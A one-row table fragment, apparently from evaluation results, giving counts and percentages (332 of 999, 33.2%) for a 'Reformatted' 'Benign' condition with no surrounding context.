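| Reformatted | Benign | 332 / 999 | 33.2% (30.4–36.2%) | 1.1% | 0.1% |
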